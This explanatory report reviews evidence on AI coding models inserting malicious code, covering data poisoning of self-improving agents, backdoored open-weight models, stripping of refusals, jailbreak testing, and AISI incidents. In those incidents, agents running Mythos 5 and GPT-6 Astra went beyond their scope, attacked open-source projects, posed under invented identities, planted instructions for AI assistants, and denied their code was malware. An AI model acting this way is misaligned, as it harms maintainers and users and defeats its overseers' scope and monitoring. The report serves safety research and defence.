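| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 60 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 0 of 60 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 60 of 60 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 30 of 30 |
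| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 60 of 60 |

Agents that had practised on clean versions of the tasks never skipped the check. The poisoned agents still skipped it in at least 28 of 30 solutions, even after more rounds of practice on clean tasks.

The attack failed against Sonnet 4.5 in one system and succeeded in two, so the result depended heavily on the surrounding software. The first system's original instructions discouraged improvements that help with only one kind of task. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite those instructions before the attack could work there, and a real attacker could not have done that. The other two systems needed no such change.

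In one of these runs, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the danger, describing the new rule as a "security anti-pattern" and proposing a safer version. The system's automated reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the system kept the insecure rule because it raised the score.

A backdoor was much harder to plant than a skipped check. In one set of tasks, code passed the tests only if it released a whole collection of records when someone used a particular keyword. In one of two runs in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B produced a tool that wrote this backdoor, and 12 of that agent's 30 later solutions contained it. gpt-oss-120b produced no such tool in its only run on these tasks. In a milder version of the tasks, where the examples contained the backdoor but the tests didn't require it, gpt-oss-120b wrote one such tool but never used it.

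In the other two systems, Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-397B also produced no backdoor tool in one run each. With so few runs, the difference between the two open-weight models could be due to chance. The experiment didn't include a backdoor test of Sonnet 4.5 in the system where Qwen3.5-397B failed, so it can't show whether a closed model would have done better.

### Models altered before release

An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need to deceive the model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a 2026 demonstration for the security company AISLE with five altered open-weight models. The models added a harmless marker to all of their fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and to none of their fixes elsewhere. They still repaired the original bugs.

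A company that tried one of these models on its own projects would have seen nothing wrong. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports the same problem in coding agents, where a backdoor stayed dormant in ordinary use and then made the agent take actions the attacker had chosen. Altering the model at first made it worse at normal tasks, but further training restored most or all of its skill, so a programming benchmark would not have exposed the change.

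The two sources disagree somewhat about how easy this is. Mada calls it trivial, while *Kerkoporta* found that a few poisoned examples were not enough to make a backdoor reliable in a modern, heavily trained model. Different tasks may explain the disagreement, since adding one fixed line is simpler than carrying out an attack over many steps.

Open weights make the clearest difference on this route, because anyone can download a model, alter it and upload the result as a useful new version. Altering a closed model in the same way would normally require access to its developer's systems. Poisoned training data could still reach either kind of model. Mada cites research by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model.

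Mada recommends downloading only weights that the developer has digitally signed, because checking the signature would reveal any later tampering. A signature does not protect users if the developer planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

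## Agents that tried to insert malicious code on their own

In July 2026, an AI agent running on Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from Anthropic, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody had asked it to attack the project. AISI then simulated similar situations, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors. AISI had switched off the companies' misuse classifiers both times, so the results show what these models can do, and sometimes do without being asked, when those filters are off. They don't measure how the models would respond to a malicious user.

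### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves success. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs, with open internet access to download tools. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

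In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for terms related to the challenge and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. It wrote a malicious change and submitted it as a fix for a crash. According to AISI's diagram, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names, hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report and used a second account to vouch for the change. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, and the second account claimed to have checked the code independently. The agent had planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that they wouldn't look coordinated.

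A maintainer refused the change. However, some of the agent's malicious code ran when a suspicious outsider tried it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. At least part of the attack therefore worked technically, but it failed because people noticed it. They did better than most of the volunteers in the ChatGPT study by Ryu and colleagues, who missed the planted flaws, but people are probably more suspicious of a change from a stranger than of an answer from their own assistant.

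Nobody was watching the agents in real time. AISI's security team found the attack on July 28, three days after the activity began, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. The team shut down the runs within about an hour.

### Why the 19 actions are not 19 separate events

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan. After deciding to attack the project, it used the emails, the second account and the hidden instructions to try to get the same change approved.

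One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) explains that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. In the other, Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup didn't work. Neither action was an attempt to insert malicious code into someone else's software.

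Counting runs is more informative than counting actions. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 Sol runs (3%) included an unsanctioned action. The other five models had none in 44 combined runs, but that is only about nine runs per model. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine runs without an incident. AISI describes one sustained attempt at malicious insertion, which proves that it can happen but is far too little to estimate how often.

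An error in AISI's task prompt contributed to this behaviour in some runs by leading the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI says the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way with the correct instructions.

The prompt also gave no rules for using the open internet and didn't forbid deceiving people, though it listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI writes that the need for such rules had not been clear with models trained to behave well.

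Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. This is a fair criticism of AISI's precautions, but it doesn't explain well why the agent attacked. A classifier might have blocked the malicious change, but the lack of a classifier gave the agent no reason to write it, and agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs.

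### Whether the model knew that its targets were real

Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If the deception came from mistaking them for characters, better information should have stopped it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, software condenses it into a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers made such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue with simulated tools, and in others they asked it about the situation.

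After about four additions of evidence that the attack would hurt someone, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would do harm and was out of scope, but attacked just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs (12%). In ordinary use, such an instruction would more often come from the user than from a summary, and the model might be more likely to follow it.

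The closed models Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

Every model started from a plan that Mythos 5 had already made, so the experiment measures whether a model will abandon an attack, not whether it would start one. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

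Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. They call this "motivated reasoning", since careless mistakes would presumably have sometimes pointed the other way. Often the models gave no justification at all. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

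Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in open-weight models, which still registered requests as harmful when they had tools but refused them less often. A model's answer to a direct question may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do halfway through a long task. Most refusal tests consist of direct questions, so they may be poor predictors of whether a model will insert malicious code during such a task.

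### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders in the same way. Other language models simulated the internet, the software and the maintainers, so no real person was at risk. Most scenarios began partway through a hard hacking challenge, after earlier attempts had failed. In these scenarios, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions did not suggest a supply-chain attack.

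OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's first results. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports newer ones. Both compare standard instructions, which didn't mention the internet, with a version that more explicitly ruled out outside targets.

| Test | Standard instructions | Explicit limits |
|---|---|---|
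| First results | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Newer results, ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

In the first results, explicit limits made attacks 30 times rarer. This suggests that Astra attacked mostly because it assumed that anything not forbidden was allowed. In the newer test, the researchers added only one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." That is encouraging for companies that want their agents to stay within bounds, but it offers no protection against a malicious user, who would leave the sentence out.

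Two attacks still occurred in the 500 runs with explicit limits, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.05% to 1.4% if the runs were independent. The limits cut the attack rate by 84% in the ten most provocative scenarios, compared with 97% in the first results.

Across all scenarios in the newer test, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. The 29% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 12%, because AISI had made the simulation more realistic and the two figures may not cover exactly the same actions.

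A typical attack was much like the one in July. Astra found that a component of the target network had the same name as an open-source project, researched the project's maintainer and wrote malicious code. It then tried to open an account under a false identity and persuade the maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after submitting a few harmless improvements to build trust.

Many runs ended when the model couldn't get past the checks for opening an account. With more time, the model might have attacked more often. The differences between models reflect skill as well as willingness, because a model that can't open an account can't submit anything.

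In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement," which Astra treated as permission in 44% of runs. An agent that asks to attack an outside project and gets this reply has some excuse for thinking it has approval, but much less if it knows that no human read the question. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding quotes AISI's Robert Kirk saying that Astra sometimes went ahead even when it knew this. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

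### The objection that Astra knew it was in a simulation

Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that nobody could get hurt, the test would be little guide to how it behaves in the real world. AISI accepts that the evidence would then be notably weaker, and Souly and colleagues think Astra may have made some of the attacks because it knew it was in a simulation.

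AISI replies that models make mistakes about whether their targets are real. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and then attacked them. A model that will attack whenever it believes its targets are simulated is dangerous if it can reason its way to that conclusion about real people.

I find no such reassurance in the exact percentages, however, because AISI's reply doesn't tell us how often Astra would attack real projects.

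The true rate could be lower if Astra is more careful when it believes people are at risk. It could also be higher, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back, as Opus 5.5 perhaps did. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their experiments on the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

OpenAI's own tests add to the uncertainty, because they rank its models the other way round.

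| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6% | 29% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted service during a very hard challenge | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious misconduct in simulated everyday coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In OpenAI's hacking test, the temptation was a vulnerable service near the assigned target, whereas overreaching in AISI's test meant going onto the internet and deceiving a stranger. Astra evidently avoided the first kind of overreach but not the second, and OpenAI warns that the zero doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary. The last row covers 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. These flags include many kinds of misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, so they don't give a rate of malicious insertion. They do suggest that serious misconduct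 is much rarer in everyday work than in scenarios designed to provoke it.

### Responses and outside review

In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. It later published an analysis of the incident. Anthropic had also investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access but were mistakenly given a real connection. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

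That is somewhat reassuring, but automated review might miss such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

OpenAI stressed that AISI's tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect how people ordinarily use its models. It promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and scope. OpenAI is right about the safeguards, since the public reaches these models through misuse classifiers and limits on access. Those protections affect how likely such an attack is in public use, but they don't explain why the models attempted one.

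So far, the detailed accounts have come from organisations with a stake in the matter. AISI ran the flawed test, and Anthropic and OpenAI built the models. AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which is due to carry out its own review.

### No comparable test of open-weight models

The models named in AISI's follow-up experiments and in its Astra test are all closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI has tested open-weight models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking skill, but has published no comparable test of whether they attack outsiders unasked. The evidence therefore can't show whether closed models are more or less prone to this than open-weight ones.

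Lack of skill is no longer a good reason to leave open-weight models out of these tests, since the best of them are only months behind closed models at hacking. A test without misuse classifiers would also be more realistic for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a downloaded copy has none.

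## Removing the safeguards of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. In tests, models altered this way complied with most or nearly all harmful requests and often kept most of their ability. The released version's refusal rate therefore matters much less than the model's ability if an attacker is willing to make or find an altered copy.

### Why the safeguards don't last

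A model learns most of what it knows, including how to program, before its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves that knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can change them further by training the model more or by editing the weights directly.

Direct editing works because refusal seems to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 13 open-weight chat models in which a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled refusal. Suppressing this pattern stopped the models from refusing and left their general abilities mostly intact.

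A downloaded copy also runs without misuse classifiers unless its user adds them, and its developer can't take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it can't do that for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

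Many attackers don't need to remove safeguards themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original releases of models without refusals and 8,164 redistributed versions. Applications that used them included tools for generating malware. With so many redistributed versions, deleting the original release would achieve little, though these figures don't show how many attackers use such models.

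### How the safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing safeguards in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They define the safety gap as a difference:

safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with them

The estimate of dangerous capability is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that a model answers correctly, multiplied by the share of openly harmful requests that it complies with. For cybersecurity, the requests were 516 questions about carrying out attacks, and an LLM judge labelled the answers.

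The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The gaps below are calculated from their published cybersecurity results, using whichever method worked better, direct editing or training on harmful examples.

| Model | Correct answers | Complied, safeguards intact | Complied, safeguards removed | Safety gap (points) |
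|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 36% | 3% | 71% | 24 |
| Llama 3B | 40% | 3% | 90% | 35 |
| Llama 8B | 46% | 1% | 98% | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 12% | 100% | 51 |
| Llama 405B | 62% | 5% | 87% | 51 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 34% | 73% | 64% | −4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 41% | 58% | 97% | 16 |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | 21% | 100% | 42 |
| Qwen 32B | 61% | 21% | 100% | 49 |
| Qwen 72B | 63% | 21% | 99% | 50 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed how many questions the models answered correctly. The gap is therefore roughly a model's knowledge multiplied by the rise in its compliance. Larger models know more, so the same rise in compliance makes a larger amount of dangerous knowledge available. The smallest Qwen models have small gaps both because they know less and because they rarely refused to begin with.

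The gap for Llama models appears to stop growing at 70 billion parameters, but the researchers couldn't produce a good edited version of the 405B model. With further training alone, the gap rises from 39 points at 70B to 51 at 405B.

The multiple-choice format also understates how much the gap grows with model size. Each question has four options, so a model that answered every question by guessing would score about 25. Correcting for this would put the gap at about 10 points for Llama 1B and 39 for Llama 3.3 70B, a fourfold increase instead of a twofold one.

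These are estimates of knowledge, though, and a model that can pick the right answer about an attack may not be able to write the code for it. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate the danger if models are worse at harmful tasks than at the harmless questions used to test their knowledge.

Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Llama 8B's compliance with the cybersecurity requests rose from 1% to 72% after training on 50 conversations, even though every answer in them was safe and many were refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own work could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

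### The Waterloo and FAR.AI study

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) announced that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The university worked with FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the Safety Gap Toolkit. The underlying paper, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim, because all 21 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and five are versions of one Llama model with experimental defences added.

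The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering, including harmless customisation, with 40 combinations of settings for each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The scores measure the quality of harmful answers, not the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

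The result is much more meaningful because the researchers limited how much ability the model could lose. When they dropped that limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18% under one method. A model that weakened might agree to almost anything but would be little use for inserting malicious code into a large application.

The study is weaker evidence that programming ability survives. When a model lost at least 10% of its general score, its scores on four other tests, including one on coding, also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Large losses therefore tend to occur together, but a model that keeps a good general score could still have become worse at programming. Ruling that out would require testing its programming directly.

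Larger models were no safer in a preliminary experiment. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 under one kind of tampering, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored about the same as Qwen3-8B. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards were brittle, including those against helping with cyberattacks.

A recent attack suggests that models can remain capable without their safeguards outside the laboratory too. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that in November an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model served by the company Prime Intellect with a publicly available copy that refused almost nothing. When the company tested the copy on two capability benchmarks, the scores hadn't changed, so customers who checked only the quality of the answers would have had no reason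 to suspect the swap.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can try to train models so that later tampering fails or ruins the model. Hossain and colleagues tested defended models released by other researchers, as well as seven defences they applied themselves. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

The most successful of the released models, which used a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended version. But it scored only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Four of the defences that the researchers applied themselves changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two models with ordinary safety training.

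Defences worked better against a weaker attack, in which training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. After tuning, one defence cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a stronger attack, every defended model in that experiment still scored at least 0.82. Such defences might therefore help against accidental damage or a small amount of poisoned data, but someone with a private copy of the model can use the stronger attack.

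Past claims of progress also deserve some caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers tested the defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues report promising results for biology but say it is unclear whether this can work for hacking, which overlaps heavily with defending computers. This approach seems even less suited to preventing malicious insertion, which requires little beyond ordinary programming skill. A developer couldn't remove that skill without making the model useless to programmers.

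### Planting flaws after refusals are gone

Carleo and colleagues ran the most direct test of malicious coding. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to add an SQL injection flaw to 70 samples of secure Python code, before and after editing the models to remove refusals. Each model made three attempts per sample. The longer samples were web applications with several pages, and the shorter ones usually handled a single task.

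| Model | Code | Refused before | Flaw added before | Flaw added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B | Shorter | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B | Shorter | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B | Shorter | 100% | 0% | 97% |

After the edit, refusals fell to zero for the two larger models and stayed at or near zero for the smallest. The 14B model could then add the flaw almost every time, though it had looked perfectly safe before. The edit did not improve the 3B model's results, because lack of skill had been limiting them. In some of its failed attempts, it copied the secure code and only added a comment.

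The results for the 7B model on longer code suggest that the edit changed little besides the model's willingness to comply. Before the edit, about 81% of the answers that weren't refusals contained the flaw. After the edit, the model never refused, and 90% of its answers contained the flaw.

The study covers only one kind of flaw, one programming language and one family of models. The researchers also spelled out the change to make in their prompts, so the task required less skill than hiding a malicious function in a large program. They didn't test whether the altered programs still did their original job.

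Evidence on detection is much scarcer, but the study provides some. Three automated scanners checked the code from the edited models, and two researchers reviewed every sample that at least one scanner flagged. According to the published counts, they confirmed that all 473 were vulnerable. CodeQL, the scanner that Yi and colleagues used on their planted flaws, had flagged only 74 of the 473, or 16%. Many samples either used database software that CodeQL didn't recognise or lacked the surrounding code it needed, so it would probably do better on complete applications. The count excludes flaws that all three scanners missed.

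Removing a model's refusals matters much less when it would have helped anyway. *MalTool* (2026) tested whether models would write malicious tools for AI agents, covering 13 kinds of harm. Three open-weight models needed an average of 2.9 attempts with safeguards and 2.5 without. The closed models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also eventually wrote tools for all 13 kinds.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

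Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and used OpenAI's own training methods. Further training reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability.

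They then trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. No version did better than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model fell short of "High" cyber capability, the threshold in OpenAI's risk policy.

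Removing refusals couldn't have raised these scores much, because the original model never refused the hacking tests. As with the 3B Qwen model, being willing to attempt the tasks didn't make up for a lack of skill. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

That conclusion doesn't apply to newer models. GLM-5.3 can already write complete exploits, so removing its refusals could make far more skill available to an attacker. The OpenAI test also didn't cover inserting malicious code into existing software. Some developers of open-weight models may not run this kind of test. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

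### What open release adds to the risk

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights does not address the real problem, because closed models can also lose their refusals if customers are allowed to train them. Gomes cites a study in which training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service compromised the model for less than $0.20. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further training could make GPT-4o-mini's answers more toxic.

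This is a good reason not to treat every closed model as safe, but both models are old. The provider of a closed model can also inspect the customer's training data, filter the resulting model's answers and close the account. Attackers can sometimes disguise harmful training data, but with an open-weight model they don't have to get past any of these checks.

Gomes also warns that restrictions could push users towards unmonitored systems. The evidence is mostly about smuggled chips and employees using banned AI tools, which makes the concern plausible but doesn't show that restricting weights would lead to more malicious code.

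The benefits to defenders are more concrete. After an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, tried to analyse the attack with closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice to other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

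Open weights are also essential for some safety research. Rodríguez and colleagues needed access to the weights to examine what happened inside their models when tools made the models refuse less often. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

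Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare a new release with. OpenAI placed weight on the small difference between gpt-oss and the open-weight models that attackers already had. If equally capable models are already available, releasing one more adds little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, a series of releases that each seem to add little risk could make very dangerous models freely available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also considering the total risk.

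The added risk of malicious insertion from open-weight models may come more from the attacker's privacy than from the lack of refusals. *MalTool* suggests that a determined attacker can get malicious code from closed models too, but the provider may notice the attempts.

### What refusal benchmarks can still measure

Benchmarks of unmodified open-weight models mostly measure how the models behave as released. The results help predict casual misuse and help companies choose a model to host behind their own controls, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get from the model.

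In MoCHA, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B refused more often than six of the seven closed models. In the tests by Carleo and colleagues, it refused every request before the edit and none afterwards. Ranking models by their refusal rate before the edit would put it among the safest, although an attacker could use the edited version.

For such an attacker, it makes more sense to assume a compliance rate near 100% and focus on whether the code works and escapes notice. In the invented example from the first section, the less skilled open-weight model complied with 70% of requests and had a 14% chance of producing a harmful result. Full compliance would raise that chance to 20%, doubling the model's skill would raise it to 28%, and both changes together would raise it to 40%.

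Researchers could make their benchmarks more informative by testing each open-weight model both as released and with its refusals removed, and by running the code it writes. They would need to check that the altered model can still program, since a badly damaged one might comply with every request without producing code that works.

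## Refusal training, filters and access checks on closed models

Every request to a closed model goes through a company that can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model or close the account, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals in private. The company's barriers seem to work well against explicit requests for advanced attacks. Requests to insert malicious code are harder to stop because they can look like ordinary work.

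### The layers of protection

Refusal training works much as it does in an open-weight model, except that users can't edit the weights. Some services do let customers weaken refusals through further training. OpenAI and Anthropic also add misuse classifiers. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations instead of text, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). That might help against disguised requests, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that the activations of open-weight models still carried information about harm even when the models complied.

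OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. The same prompt can therefore get different answers from different accounts, and a researcher whose account isn't considered higher risk won't see the additional refusals.

The last layer limits who can use a model's full abilities. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for testers and for defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which is public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has restricted access.

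Researchers who test only the finished service can miss the failure of a single layer. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the biology classifiers off. The model rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests before its release. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

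Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. Almost all of the protection came from the filters, but an outsider with an ordinary account would not have noticed this.

The published cyberattack tests cover different layers of protection. OpenAI's jailbreak tests measured the model alone. AISI's tests of unrequested attacks also measured the model alone, with the misuse classifiers off. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with safeguards on.

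### Jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In public use, classifiers would probably stop some of the requests that the models didn't refuse.

But the comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card, the report on its safety tests, that the fixed jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. It acknowledges that this lowers the earlier GPT models' scores.

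Selecting prompts this way can give equally safe models very different refusal rates. Suppose 10% of all jailbreaks work on each of two models, and whether a jailbreak works on one is independent of whether it works on the other. If testers keep only the prompts that worked on the first model, it will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since Sol still refused most of the prompts.

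Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes them a good check on whether Astra had learned only to recognise the attacks it trained on. Astra still had an advantage because the attackers had targeted older models, whereas someone who wants malicious code from Astra will look for Astra's own weaknesses.

OpenAI also used attackers that converse with the model and change tactics based on its answers. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if none of them produces unsafe help. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. I find this more convincing than the result on fixed prompts, because these attackers could adapt to the model and differed considerably from the ones in Astra's training.

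The improvement may not have lasted, so the 91.5% from September is an uncertain guide to the current models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that jailbreak resistance got worse in the two models it released in November. OpenAI responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix.

### Repeated attempts

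If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and n = 50, this gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the true chance can be much higher or lower. In each of these invented cases, the attacker plans 50 attempts and the first has a 2% chance of success:

| What happens | Chance of at least one success |
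|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 64% |
| The provider bans the attacker after five attempts | 10% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by one percentage point after every ten attempts | 87% |
| The attacker repeats one request, and the safeguards always fail on 2% of requests and never on the rest | 2% |

A ban works only if the attacker can't easily come back. Ten accounts with five attempts each would restore the original 64%, unless the provider links the accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who spread their work over several accounts.

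Finding a jailbreak that works on many requests can also make later attempts more likely to succeed, because people can reuse or share it until the provider notices and blocks it. OpenAI retests new models against the jailbreaks it already knows about and says it will investigate new reports around the clock.

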